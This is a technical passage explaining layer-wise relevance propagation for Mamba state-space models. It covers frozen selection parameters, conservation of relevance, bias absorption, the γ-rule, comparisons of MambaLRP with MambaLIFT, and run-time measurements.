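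Freezing the parameters reverses the order because it removes the relevance that tokens received for setting them, and the second token had received more of it. Of the second token's 5 units, 1 is for its content, 1 for setting B̄_2 and 3 for setting C_2, which multiplies the entire state. Of the first token's 4, 2 are for its content and 2 for setting B̄_1. Conservation alone does not require the reversal, since dividing both Gradient×Input scores by 3 would give 1.33 and 1.67, which also sum to 3 but keep the second token ranked higher.

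### Proposition 4.2

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use Proposition 4.2 to locate this surplus in a general selective scan. The proof compares the relevance of two groups of quantities, one of which is one step closer to the output. The comparison works only if the first group passes all its relevance to the second and the second receives none from elsewhere.

The scan as usually written does not allow this grouping. The block computes C_t from the token u_t, so u_t influences the output y_t directly as well as through the new state h_t. Relevance therefore reaches u_t by two routes that belong to different steps.

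Their solution is to store a copy of the current token in the state. The enlarged state is H_t = (h_t, u_t), and three changes to the matrices produce it:

- Ā_t gains a block of zeros, which erases the previous token's copy.
- B̄_t gains an identity matrix, which writes the current token into the copy.
- C_t gains zeros, so the copy does not add anything to the output.

The scan computes the same outputs as before, but C_t is now a function of the state H_t. The skip term, which the derivation leaves out, also fits into this form: replacing the zeros in C_t with D makes the output C_t h_t + D u_t.

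With this change, H_t depends only on u_t and H_(t−1), and y_(t−1) depends only on H_(t−1). H_t and y_(t−1) do not depend on each other, and neither do u_t and H_(t−1). All the relevance that H_t and y_(t−1) receive must go to u_t and H_(t−1), so under conservation the two pairs would have the same total relevance.

Let θ_t = (Ā_t, B̄_t, C_(t−1)) be the parameters between the two groups, and let R(·) stand for the Gradient×Input relevance of a quantity, summed over its components. The chain rule separates the influence of u_t and H_(t−1) into a direct part, with θ_t held fixed, and a part that goes through θ_t. The direct part of the state update gives

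(∂f/∂H_t) · (Ā_t H_(t−1) + B̄_t u_t) = (∂f/∂H_t) · H_t = R(H_t)

because the sum in brackets is the new state. In the same way, the direct part of the readout gives (∂f/∂y_(t−1)) · C_(t−1) H_(t−1), which is R(y_(t−1)). Adding the part that goes through the parameters gives the proposition:

R(u_t) + R(H_(t−1)) = R(H_t) + R(y_(t−1)) + ε_t

ε_t = (∂f/∂θ_t) (∂θ_t/∂u_t) u_t + (∂f/∂θ_t) (∂θ_t/∂H_(t−1)) H_(t−1)

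The first term of the residual ε_t comes from Ā_t and B̄_t, which depend on the current token. The second term comes from C_(t−1), which depends on the previous token's copy in the state. If the parameters did not depend on the input, both derivatives of θ_t would be zero and relevance would be conserved.

The proposition shows where the extra 6 units arise in the two-token example. The enlarged state at position 2 is (3, 1). The output is the product of its two components, so each component receives a relevance of 3, as at the output gate.

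| Backward step | Total before | Residual | Total after | Parameter responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From y_2 to the state at position 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | C_2 |
| From that state to u_2 and the state at position 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | B̄_2 |
| From the state at position 1 to u_1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | B̄_1 |

The final total of 9 includes the 5 units that u_2 received in the second step. All three residuals are positive here because B̄_t and C_t are proportional to the input, but the decay behaves differently.

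### A decay that depends on the input

Now let the decay at the second step be exp(−u_2), which is Mamba's formula exp(τ_t A) with A = −1 and a step size equal to the input. The output becomes

y_2 = u_1² u_2 exp(−u_2) + u_2³

The first term, which can be called m, is what the state remembers of the first token. Gradient×Input assigns 2m of it to u_1. The derivative with respect to u_2 has one part from the readout and one of opposite sign from the decay, and the relevance of u_2 from this term is (1 − u_2)m. Together the two tokens receive

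(3 − u_2) · m

The 3 comes from the content u_1, the parameter B̄_1 and the readout C_2, which each contribute m. The decay contributes −u_2 · m because a larger u_2 would erase more of the state. The table gives the values for u_1 = 2.

| u_2 | Remembered term m | Factor 3 − u_2 | Relevance of u_1 | Relevance of u_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 2 | 2.94 | 0.00 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1 | 2.17 | −1.08 | 1.08 |
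| 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 1.64 | −1.23 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.19 | −1.19 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.29 | −1 | 0.59 | −0.88 | −0.29 |

The same formula thus produces every kind of failure, depending on u_2. Below u_2 = 2 the relevance of the remembered term is inflated, between 2 and 3 part of it is lost, and above 3 the total has the wrong sign. At 2 the sum is correct, but only because two errors cancel. With frozen parameters, u_1 would receive the full 1.08 and u_2 nothing from this term. The other term of the output, u_2³, always receives relevance equal to three times its value, so a single correction factor for the whole output would not work.

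In a longer sequence, every later token adds its own decay. If the decay at step j is exp(−u_j), the factor for a remembered token becomes 3 minus the sum of the later inputs up to the readout. With later inputs of 0.5 each, the factor is 2 after two steps, 0 after six and −2 after ten, so Gradient×Input would overstate the relevance of recent tokens and reverse its sign for distant ones.

In this simple version, the reversal has little effect, because a sum of 3 also means that only e^(−3), or 5 per cent, of the remembered content is left. The effect can be larger with Mamba's actual formula for the step size, because the softplus contains a learned constant. With this constant, a small change in the input can change the step size by a much larger proportion.

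Suppose that A = −1, that the constant alone would give a step size of 0.001, and that every token raises the step size to 0.1. These values are invented but lie within the range in which Gu and Dao start training. With B̄_t = τ_t B_t, the factor for a token carried through k steps is about 7.4 − 0.44k. The content, the input projection and the readout together contribute 3, the step size with which the token was written contributes 4.4, and each later decay subtracts 0.44.

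Carrying a token for one step would inflate its relevance about sevenfold. After 17 steps the factor is close to zero, although the state still holds 18 per cent of the token's original contribution. After 27 steps the factor is about −4.5, and the total relevance attached to the remaining 7 per cent is −0.3 times the original contribution. Trained models have many channels and varying step sizes, so their errors will not follow this pattern exactly, but the calculation shows that relevance can change sign while the state still holds some of the token's content.

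### The frozen scan

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repair the scan by freezing all three matrices. With square brackets marking frozen quantities, the recurrence becomes

h_t = [Ā_t] h_(t−1) + [B̄_t] u_t

y_t = [C_t] h_t

In the backward pass, relevance no longer enters the projections that compute τ_t, B_t and C_t, so the derivatives of θ_t in Proposition 4.2 are zero and the residual disappears. For a given input, the selective scan then behaves like a scan with fixed parameters, although the matrices still differ between positions and change with the input.

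Freezing B̄_t as a whole also makes the backward rule the same for both of the formulas that can compute B̄_t. The rule uses only the value the code computed, and the step size receives no relevance through either formula.

The equation for one step extends to the whole sequence. Without the residual, it reads

R(u_t) + R(H_(t−1)) = R(H_t) + R(y_(t−1))

Adding this equation over all T positions places the relevance of every intermediate state once on each side, where it cancels. The initial state is zero and has no relevance. Only y_T reads the last state, so the relevance of that state equals R(y_T). What remains is

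Σ_t R(u_t) = Σ_t R(y_t)

The tokens entering the scan therefore have the same total relevance as the outputs leaving it, however long the sequence is. This argument assumes that the initial state is zero. If the scan started from a state saved after an earlier passage, that state would receive part of the relevance, and the new passage's tokens would receive only the rest.

### Explicit rules for the state and the token

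The same procedure can be written as LRP rules without reference to gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues state them for general matrices, in which any state value may feed any other. Mamba's diagonal A makes them simpler, because each new state value is the sum of only two contributions, Ā_t h_(t−1) from the old value and B̄_t u_t from the token. For one channel with one state value and no skip term, the rules are

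R(h_(t−1)) = R(y_(t−1)) · C_(t−1) h_(t−1) / y_(t−1) + R(h_t) · Ā_t h_(t−1) / h_t

R(u_t) = R(h_t) · B̄_t u_t / h_t

A state receives relevance from the output at its own position and from the next state, which retains part of it. The first rule adds these two amounts. The second gives the token a fraction of the new state's relevance equal to the fraction of that state the token contributed. The first fraction in the first rule is 1 when there is only one state value; when there are several, each receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output, and the token's relevance is summed over all of them. A skip term also contributes to y_t, and its share of the relevance goes directly to u_t.

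In the two-token example, y_2 passes its relevance of 3 to h_2. That state is the sum of 2 from h_1 and 1 from the second token, so h_1 receives 2 and u_2 receives 1. All of h_1 comes from the first token, which therefore receives the full 2.

These are the proportional rules for a weighted sum, applied once per step. They follow the signal-take-all rule, with u_t as the signal and the matrices as its gates, whereas MambaLRP uses the half rule at the output gate. Freezing the matrices inside the scan avoids the ambiguity that You and colleagues found in repeated halving, because the token's value receives all the relevance.

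### Early tokens and the product of decays

Unrolling the rules gives the relevance that a token at position s receives from the output at position t:

(∂f/∂y_t) · C_t Ā_t Ā_(t−1) … Ā_(s+1) B̄_s u_s

Apart from the leading derivative, this is the token's term in the sum for y_t. The frozen scan therefore divides relevance according to each token's contribution to the state that C_t maps to the output. Attention-style methods use the same coefficients, but relevance also depends on the value u_s and its sign.

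The product of decays determines how far back relevance can travel. With A = −1 and a step size of 0.1 at every position, e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, of a token's contribution remains after 50 steps. With a step size of 0.001, 95 per cent remains. A token with a large step size can erase earlier content from a channel's state, which cuts off the relevance of everything before it in that channel.

Arras and colleagues derived the same structure for LSTMs in 2019. Relevance for an early input passes through a product of forget gates, which tends to shrink exponentially unless the gates equal one. They concluded that only the most recent steps would receive much relevance, and proposed an LSTM whose forget gate is always one, so that neither the stored memory nor the relevance propagated back through it fades.

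The fading is appropriate in an explanation of an unmodified network because, unlike the doubling at the output gate, it reflects what happens in the forward pass. If the state retains 1 per cent of what a token wrote to it, the output contains no more than that, so the content route gives the token 1 per cent of its original share. A map that favours recent words can therefore be accurate when the channel retains little of earlier ones.

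Mamba can avoid the fading by using small step sizes for tokens that should leave the state unchanged, and relevance can also travel through different channels and blocks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined how far relevance reaches in practice. They gave the pretrained 130-million-parameter model 127 passages of up to 8,192 tokens from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and asked for a summary. For each of ten generated tokens, they located the ten most relevant tokens in the preceding text.

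Most of the tokens with high relevance were among the last few, but some came from all parts of the passage. For example, when the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, earlier dates in the text had high relevance. The experiment shows that the product of decays does not confine relevance to the end of a long text. The study did not remove the distant tokens, so it does not establish that the model needed them.

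### Small denominators

The explicit rules divide by h_t, which can be close to zero when the old state and the new token nearly cancel. Suppose the old state contributes 2 and the token −1.99, so h_t = 0.01. The old state then receives 200 times the relevance of h_t, and the token receives −199 times that relevance.

These large factors multiply a small relevance, because under the frozen rules the relevance of h_t is proportional to h_t. If the derivative of the output with respect to h_t is 1, the relevance is 0.01. The old state then receives 2 and the token −1.99, which are their contributions. Large relevances of opposite sign are correct here because each contribution would have a large effect if the other were missing.

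An implementation of the explicit rules still has to divide by a very small number, so it usually needs the stabilising term. Arras and colleagues used a stabiliser of 0.001 with signal-take-all in their film-review test. Here, that value raises the denominator from 0.01 to 0.011. The old state then receives 1.82 and the token −1.81, and each loses 9 per cent of its relevance. At h_t = 3, the same stabiliser would remove only 0.03 per cent.

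The losses multiply along the sequence, so relevance that passed through ten states of 0.01 would keep only 39 per cent of its proper size. If the old state and the token contributed 2 and −2, they would cancel exactly and h_t would have no relevance to pass on. The stabilised rule would then give zero to both, and neither contribution would appear in the map.

Gradient×Input on the frozen scan avoids the division by multiplying the derivative by each contribution, so it returns 2 and −2 even when the state is zero. Arras and colleagues (2025) give this as an advantage of the gradient implementation over the explicit rule for linear layers, because the explicit rule's stabiliser is somewhat arbitrary and dampens relevance most where the denominator is small. The argument is stronger for a scan, which repeats the operation at every position.

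One can also prevent the cancellation in LSTMs by changing the network. Arras and colleagues proposed memory cells whose inputs are always positive, so the state never decreases. In Mamba, however, B̄_t u_t can have either sign, so new tokens can cancel old evidence at any step.

### What freezing leaves out

The frozen rule gives a token no relevance for its effect on the parameters. In the two-token example, setting u_1 to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and this drop of 2 equals the token's frozen relevance. Setting u_2 to zero lowers the output from 3 to 0, because the state is no longer read, but u_2 has a frozen relevance of only 1. The frozen rule therefore ranks the first token higher, even though removing the second lowers the output more.

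The omission can be larger when a token changes what the state retains. For example, a channel might hold negative evidence of −4 from a film review when the model reads the word "however". The word adds nothing to this channel, but its values in other channels raise this channel's step size to 3. With A = −1, 5 per cent of the old evidence remains and the state becomes −0.2. If the output reads this state with a weight of 1, the frozen rule assigns −0.2 to the earlier words and 0 to "however", even though the output would have been −4 without that word.

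The relevances in this case sum correctly to −0.2, so they pass a conservation check. Ordinary gradients would not give a satisfactory answer either. If the step size were proportional to the input, Gradient×Input would assign "however" a relevance of +0.6, far less than the 3.8 by which the word raised the output. This is because the gradient measures only the effect of a further increase in the step size, which is small once the state has lost 95 per cent of its content.

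Frozen parameters still affect the relevance map because their values determine how much relevance goes to each token's content. A token with a large step size writes strongly into the state, and the resulting large B̄_t u_t increases its relevance if later outputs read that content.

Signal-take-all makes the same omission in LSTMs. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) introduced this rule and justifies it by noting that the gate has already determined, in the forward pass, how much of the source to keep. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats gates as weights that change at each time step, which also describes Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t in the frozen scan well. Arras and colleagues report that LRP with this rule was one of the two best methods in that paper's test on subject-verb agreement.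 However, *RUDDER* (2018) warns that a network may use its gates even though they receive no relevance, which can lead to inconsistencies.

How much this omission matters depends on how much a model relies on selection. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests that reliance by freezing the parameters in the forward pass. This replaces them with values that no longer respond to the input, so it changes the model's predictions, unlike freezing in LRP.

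In one test, the 130-million-parameter Mamba language model received random token sequences, each repeated once. The model can predict the second copy only by recalling the first. Freezing either B or C reduced copying accuracy to zero, while predictions within the first copy remained about as good as before. Freezing the step size to a fixed profile over positions preserved some copying ability.

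The image model MambaVision-T depended much less on selection. Freezing all three parameters in a single Mamba layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. Freezing them in every Mamba layer, while keeping a fixed profile over positions, lowered it by 0.79 points, about a fifth of the drop from disabling those layers entirely. The joint effect was much larger than the single-layer effects suggested, probably because the other layers could compensate when only one was frozen.

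These results suggest that the frozen rule leaves more unexplained when a language model has to look something up than when MambaVision classifies an image, although they do not measure errors in LRP maps. In the copying task, the current token must determine what the model retrieves from its state. The frozen scan assigns relevance to the retrieved content but none to the current token for selecting that content through C_t.

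The step size can be informative on its own. *Training-free Token Reduction for Vision Mamba* (2025) interprets it as an input gate, averages it over the feature channels and ranks image patches by the result. The method thus measures importance with a quantity to which the frozen scan assigns no relevance. The step size cannot replace a signed relevance score, however, because a large value shows that a patch can strongly affect the state, but not whether the explained class depends on that effect, or in which direction.

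Freezing the selection parameters is an assumption about what should count as a contribution, not a requirement of conservation. Arras and colleagues describe such linearisation as a simplification that decomposition methods accept to divide up the actual prediction. Of the three repairs in MambaLRP, removing this one lowered the perturbation scores most, so its practical benefit is considerable. Kakati and Puhan instead count the selection parameters as contributing, and measure their share against a reference input.

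## The complete 2024 method and the relevance it still loses

MambaLRP combines the rules for the SiLU, the scan and the output gate with one rule for normalisation layers and another for convolutions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues implement all of these rules as changes to an ordinary gradient, so the method works on a trained model without changing its predictions. Some relevance is still lost because trained networks contain biases and other learned constants that affect the output but are not part of the input.

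### From forward pass to relevance map

The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the input and choose the output to explain, such as the score of the predicted class. During this pass, freeze the quantities in the table below.
2. Run one backward pass from that output to the input.
3. Multiply each input value by its derivative.

| Operation | What the model computes | What the method freezes |
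|---|---|---|
| SiLU, in both branches | x · σ(x) | σ(x) |
| Selective scan | h_t = Ā_t h_(t-1) + B̄_t u_t and y_t = C_t h_t | Ā_t, B̄_t and C_t |
| Output gate | z_A · z_B | half of the product |
| Normalisation | the vector divided by its size | the size |
| Linear layer | weighted sums | nothing |

In a language model, the input values are the coordinates of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. A token's relevance is the total relevance of its coordinates, and a pixel's relevance is the total relevance of its colour channels.

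A block with a single token shows how the rules work together. Suppose the token has the value 2 and both branches pass it unchanged to their SiLUs, which each output 1.76. Suppose also that B̄_1 and C_1 are proportional to the scan's input and that their product here is 0.5. The scan then outputs 0.88, and the gate multiplies this by 1.76 to give 1.55.

The token is the only input, so it should receive the full 1.55. MambaLRP sends half of this, about 0.78, through each branch, and both halves reach the token unchanged. Plain Gradient×Input assigns the token 7.69, almost five times the correct amount, because the gate gives each branch the full 1.55, the scan triples the amount in the main branch, and each SiLU adds 24 per cent.

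Leaving out one freeze can bring back much of the error. In the two-token scan with an output of 3, freezing Ā_t and B̄_t but not C_t would give the tokens relevances of 2 and 4, which add up to 6, twice the output.

The published pseudocode obtains the SiLU's frozen sigmoid by dividing SiLU(x) by x, which is undefined at x = 0. Computing σ(x) directly gives the same rule without the division.

### Normalisation inside a residual network

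Mamba models commonly use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and usually adds a learned shift at the end.

Both layers cause the relevance collapse described earlier, so one might expect the Gradient×Input relevances of the whole input to sum to almost zero. They generally do not, because the residual path bypasses the normalisation layer at the start of each block. Suppose that a block receives the vector (3, 0) and adds (0, 4), and that a final normalisation layer divides the result, (3, 4), by its length of 5. The model's two scores are then 0.6 and 0.8. (Using the length instead of the root mean square keeps the numbers simple.)

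| Score explained | Relevance on the residual path | Relevance of the block's output | Sum at the input, Gradient×Input | Sum at the input, frozen sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.288 | 0.288 | −0.288 | 0.8 |

At the final normalisation, the two amounts in each row cancel. The block's share then passes back through the block's own normalisation layer, where it sums to zero, so only the residual path's share reaches the input. The input receives 64 per cent of the relevance it should for the first score, and its total has the wrong sign for the second.

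Ali and colleagues repair this by treating the divisor as a constant. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can stay in the backward pass. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the rest of the block also conserves relevance.

As in the scan, freezing leaves out part of an input's effect. In the example, the frozen rule gives the 4 no relevance for the first score, although removing the 4 would shorten the vector and raise that score from 0.6 to 1.

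### The γ-rule for convolutions

In a deep network, the gradient can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a problem known as gradient shattering. This makes relevance maps noisy even if they conserve relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reduce this noise in Vim-S by applying the generalised γ-rule to the convolution in each block.

Before dividing a unit's relevance in proportion to the contributions, the γ-rule increases every contribution that has the same sign as the unit's total. Let c_ik = a_i w_ik be the contribution of unit i to unit k, and let s_ik equal c_ik if its sign matches that of Σ_h c_hk and zero otherwise. The rule is then

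R_(i←k) = R_k · (c_ik + γ s_ik) / Σ_h (c_hk + γ s_hk)

With γ = 0, this is the basic rule. As γ grows, the contributions that oppose the total receive a smaller share. The original γ-rule increases positive weights, which works if all activations are positive. The generalised form also covers negative activations, for which a negative weight makes a positive contribution.

The rule most affects a unit whose contributions nearly cancel, as in the earlier example of 6, −2 and −3.9. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the unit's relevance.

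| Contribution | Basic rule | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 4.69 |
| −2 | −20 | −1.25 |
| −3.9 | −39 | −2.44 |
| Sum: 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The basic rule divides by 0.1, while the γ-rule divides by 0.1 + 0.25 × 6 = 1.6. For any γ above zero, the denominator has the same sign as the total and is at least 1 + γ times as large, so it can be zero only if the total is zero.

Under the γ-rule, however, the relevances no longer equal the contributions. If the derivative of the output with respect to this unit is 1, the unit has a relevance of 0.1, and the basic rule returns the contributions themselves: 6, −2 and −3.9. The γ-rule returns 0.47, −0.13 and −0.24. It hides the large opposing contributions to this unit, which is useful if they are mostly noise and misleading if they are real evidence. Both sets of relevances sum to 0.1, so a conservation check cannot distinguish them.

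Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose γ = 0.25 for Vim-S and kept the basic rule in its linear layers. They used the basic rule throughout the language models because the γ-rule brought no discernible improvement there.

### How constants absorb relevance

None of these rules covers a bias. For a layer y = Wx + b, multiplying the inputs by their derivatives and adding the results gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = Σ_k y_k · ∂f/∂y_k − Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂y_k

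The first sum on the right is the relevance above the layer, and the second is the relevance that the bias absorbs. The derivatives are those of the model with the frozen quantities, so they already include the repairs.

Suppose a convolution in a Mamba block adds 1.5 from the tokens and 0.5 from its bias, then passes the total of 2 to the SiLU, which outputs 1.76. If we explain this output, the tokens receive 1.32 of the relevance and the bias absorbs 0.44. The same bias acts at every position, and the scan carries its effects forward along with the content of the tokens.

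The learned shift in LayerNorm works like a bias. The constant inside the step size does not absorb any relevance in MambaLRP, because the frozen scan sends none to the step size. Adding the absorbed amounts D_ℓ over all layers ℓ gives the entire gap, as Kakati and Puhan point out:

f_c(x) − Σ_i R_i = Σ_ℓ D_ℓ

where f_c(x) is the score for class c. This equation assumes that every other operation conserves relevance. The absorbed amounts can have either sign, so they may partly cancel. A small gap therefore does not show that the constants had little influence.

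A method can conserve relevance by dividing the bias's share among the inputs. In the earlier example, with contributions of 6, −2 and 2 and a bias of 2, the inputs would receive 8, −2.67 and 2.67, which sum to the full output of 8. However, this credits the inputs with an effect that would have occurred without them.

The same choice arises in other methods for Mamba. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) divides each Mamba layer's output among the tokens. It adds the convolution's bias to the term for a single position in the convolution window, but leaves out a normalisation layer's offset because it belongs to no token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues likewise treat biases as not normally attributable to the input.

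### Two measurements of conservation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted each example's output score against the sum of its relevances. They used SST-2, a set of English film reviews, for the language model and the image collection ImageNet for Vim-S. If a method conserves relevance, all points lie on the line where the score equals the sum. Gradient×Input severely violated conservation in both models, and MambaLRP largely repaired this. The researchers attributed the remaining discrepancy to biases in the linear and convolution layers. The plots show a clear improvement but do not quantify the remaining error.

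Kakati and Puhan calculated such numbers for two sizes of VMamba, VMamba-T and VMamba-B, on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they divided the difference between the relevance sum and its target by the target's magnitude, then took the median over all images.

| Method | Target of the sum | Median error, VMamba-T | Fit, VMamba-T | Median error, VMamba-B | Fit, VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
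| Gradient×Input | class score | 0.82 | −91.8 | 0.86 | −326.7 |
| MambaLRP | class score | 0.31 | −32.8 | 0.19 | −38.6 |
| MambaLIFT | class score minus its reference value | 0.00000012 | 1.000 | 0.00000018 | 1.000 |

On a typical image, Gradient×Input did little better than a method that gave every pixel a relevance of zero, which would have an error of 1. MambaLRP did much better, but for half of the images the sum of its relevances was still off by at least 31 per cent on VMamba-T and 19 per cent on VMamba-B.

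The fit measures how closely the sums match the targets. It is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared deviation of the targets from their mean, so it is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that always returns the mean target. The values in the table imply that MambaLRP's root-mean-square error was about six times the standard deviation of the class scores. For Gradient×Input, it was about 10 times on VMamba-T and 18 times on VMamba-B.

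The sums can rise and fall with the scores even when the fit is negative. Suppose three images have scores of 8, 9 and 10, and a method loses 30 per cent of each, leaving sums of 5.6, 6.3 and 7. The sums rank the images perfectly, but the fit is −10 because the scores lie close together. The fit also squares the errors, so a few very large ones can worsen it considerably. This may explain why, with MambaLRP, VMamba-B had a lower median error than VMamba-T but a slightly worse fit.

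### Why the measurements differ

The architecture explains part of the difference between the two studies. Kakati and Puhan note that Vim-S uses RMSNorm, which has no shift, and contains no MLP blocks (pairs of ordinary linear layers with an activation between them). VMamba has an MLP in every block and uses LayerNorm before the scan module, inside it and before the MLP. VMamba-T has 14 blocks and therefore 42 LayerNorm shifts, as well as biases in its MLPs, convolutions and classifier. To take an invented figure, if each shift absorbed 0.7 per cent of the score with the same sign, the shifts alone would absorb 29 per cent of it.

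Kakati and Puhan also had to adapt MambaLRP to VMamba, a model it was not designed for. The versions of VMamba they used have no output gate, so the half rule does not affect their figures, but the adaptation needs rules for four scan directions and for the GELU activation in the MLPs. The preprint leaves the detailed settings to code that is meant to accompany it, so it is hard to rule out that some of the relevance loss comes from the adaptation.

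One could test whether the biases and shifts explain the whole loss by adding up the relevance each absorbs and comparing the total with the missing amount. If the two differed, some other operation would still violate conservation. Kakati and Puhan give the equation for the gap but not this breakdown, so their audit shows that the adapted method loses a substantial amount of relevance on VMamba, but not where it is lost. The audit does not contradict the 2024 result for Vim-S, since neither study measured the other's model.

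MambaLIFT's error is not comparable with the other two because MambaLIFT attributes a different quantity, the change in the class score between a reference input and the actual one. Constants present in both runs cancel in the subtraction.

For example, the unit with contributions of 6, −2 and 2 and a bias of 2 has an output of 8 for the actual input and 2 for a reference of zero. Gradient×Input and a reference-based method both assign relevances of 6, −2 and 2, which sum to 6. This is an error of 25 per cent against the output of 8, but no error against the difference of 6 between the two outputs. MambaLIFT's tiny error therefore does not mean that it recovers the relevance MambaLRP lost, because it explains only the difference from the reference output and not the whole score.

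### Errors that a conservation check misses

Kakati and Puhan checked their own method in more detail than they checked the baselines. They repeated the forward and backward computations in 64-bit precision and compared the relevance sum with its target at 138 points in VMamba-T, at 194 in VMamba-B, and at 11 points within each scan module. The largest relative error was below 2 × 10^(−15), about the size of rounding errors at this precision.

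To find out whether their tests would notice a mistake, they then introduced four faults on purpose:

- They swapped scan directions.
- They left out the routes by which the scan's input reaches the output as content, through the state and through the skip term.
- They used a wrong slope for the SiLU at units whose value was the same for the input and the reference.
- They ran the backward pass of the scan with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers.

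The tests detected all four faults, but one of them, the wrong slope, did not break conservation. MambaLIFT calculates relevance by multiplying a coefficient by the change from the reference. For a unit that has not changed, the product is zero whatever the coefficient is, so the wrong slope does not affect the sum.

A different test exposed the wrong slope. As the reference approaches the input, MambaLIFT's coefficients should approach the ordinary gradient, provided the convolutions use γ = 0, but with the wrong slope they did not. The slope matters even where a unit contributes nothing, because a correct derivative describes how the output would respond if that unit changed.

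This test cannot check MambaLRP, whose coefficients are supposed to differ from the gradient. One can instead compare the frozen-gradient version with the explicit rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give for each operation. Comparing the individual relevances as well as the total would reveal errors that cancel in the sum.

### Run time and memory

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues timed the methods with and without the fast kernels, which are programs optimised for running Mamba on graphics processors. They used the 130-million-parameter language model, short biographies as input, and one A100 graphics processor. Attention Rollout and MambaAttr are attention-style methods, and MambaAttr also uses gradients.

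| Method | Seconds without fast kernels | Seconds with fast kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.756 | 0.034 |
| MambaLRP | 0.435 | 0.031 |
| SmoothGrad | 22.98 | 0.979 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.81 | 0.974 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.16 | not reported |
| MambaAttr | 2.67 | not reported |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients took about 30 times as long as Gradient×Input because each used 30 gradient evaluations. MambaLRP was slightly faster than Gradient×Input, probably because no relevance flows through the projections that compute the selection parameters, so the backward pass can skip them.

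Kakati and Puhan measured time and peak memory per image on a smaller graphics processor, an RTX 5060 with 8 GB of memory. MambaLIFT normally averages its maps over four references, which it can process one at a time or together.

| Method | Seconds, VMamba-T | Seconds, VMamba-B | Gigabytes, VMamba-T | Gigabytes, VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass alone | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
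| Gradient×Input | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| LRP-LN | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| MambaLRP | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.510 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.205 | 0.522 | 1.21 | 3.22 |
| MambaLIFT, one reference | 2.17 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| MambaLIFT, four in turn | 8.66 | 12.9 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| MambaLIFT, four together | 3.17 | 6.77 | 2.26 | 5.14 |

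MambaLRP takes twice as long as Gradient×Input in this implementation, although it was slightly faster in the 2024 measurements. It is still several times faster than the methods that average many gradients. On VMamba-T, MambaLIFT with four references takes between 57 and 155 times as long as MambaLRP, partly because it uses 64-bit arithmetic while the other methods use the model's normal 32-bit numbers.

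Like any method based on a backward pass, MambaLRP stores intermediate values from the forward pass in memory, and their number grows with sequence length. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. MambaLRP also requires access to the model's internal gradients, which companies do not usually provide for proprietary models.

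### Mamba-2 and relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that their rules also suit other models with similar components, and cite Mamba-2, the 2024 successor to Mamba, as one example. Pitorro and Treviso, however, regard MambaLRP as defined only for the original Mamba and leave it out of their comparisons on Mamba-2. They say Mamba-2 changes the block in three ways that matter here.

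First, Mamba-2 uses one decay value for a whole group of state values at each step, whereas Mamba can give each state value its own decay. Freezing works the same way in both cases. Second, Mamba-2 computes the selection parameters directly from the block's input instead of from u_t. The grouping in Proposition 4.2 would need a different copy of the input in the state, but the frozen rule does not change, because it sends no relevance to the parameters wherever they come from.

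The third change requires an additional rule. Mamba-2 places a GroupNorm layer, which normalises groups of channels, directly after the output gate. With an ordinary gradient, the relevance of the entire branch would sum to almost zero at this layer, before reaching the gate. Freezing the divisor would prevent this. Pitorro and Treviso treat the layer similarly in their method, as a fixed linear map plus an offset. The existing rules therefore seem sufficient for Mamba-2, with the offset as another constant that absorbs relevance, but neither study measures how well this extension conserves relevance.

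The rules are also useful beyond relevance maps. Researchers who study circuits, the small sets of components behind a particular behaviour, often replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and observe how the output changes. This is called activation patching, and repeating it for every component is slow. A faster approximation multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces that gradient with LRP coefficients, including the half rule for gates and the frozen rules for activations and normalisation, in a method called relevance patching.

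They tested relevance patching on Transformers, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to name the recipient of an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its scores had a correlation of 0.956 with those from activation patching, compared with 0.006 for the gradient version. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with another fast method, based on Integrated Gradients, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' component scores for the same example, however, had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36.

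## Giving the selection parameters a share of the relevance

The frozen scan in MambaLRP assigns relevance to a token for what it writes into the state, but not for how it changes what the state keeps or what the model reads from it. MambaLIFT, by Kakati and Puhan, also assigns relevance to the step size τ_t, the input projection B_t and the readout C_t, and passes it back to the tokens that set them. It runs the model on the image and a reference image, such as random noise, and explains the difference between the two outputs.

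### Explaining a difference

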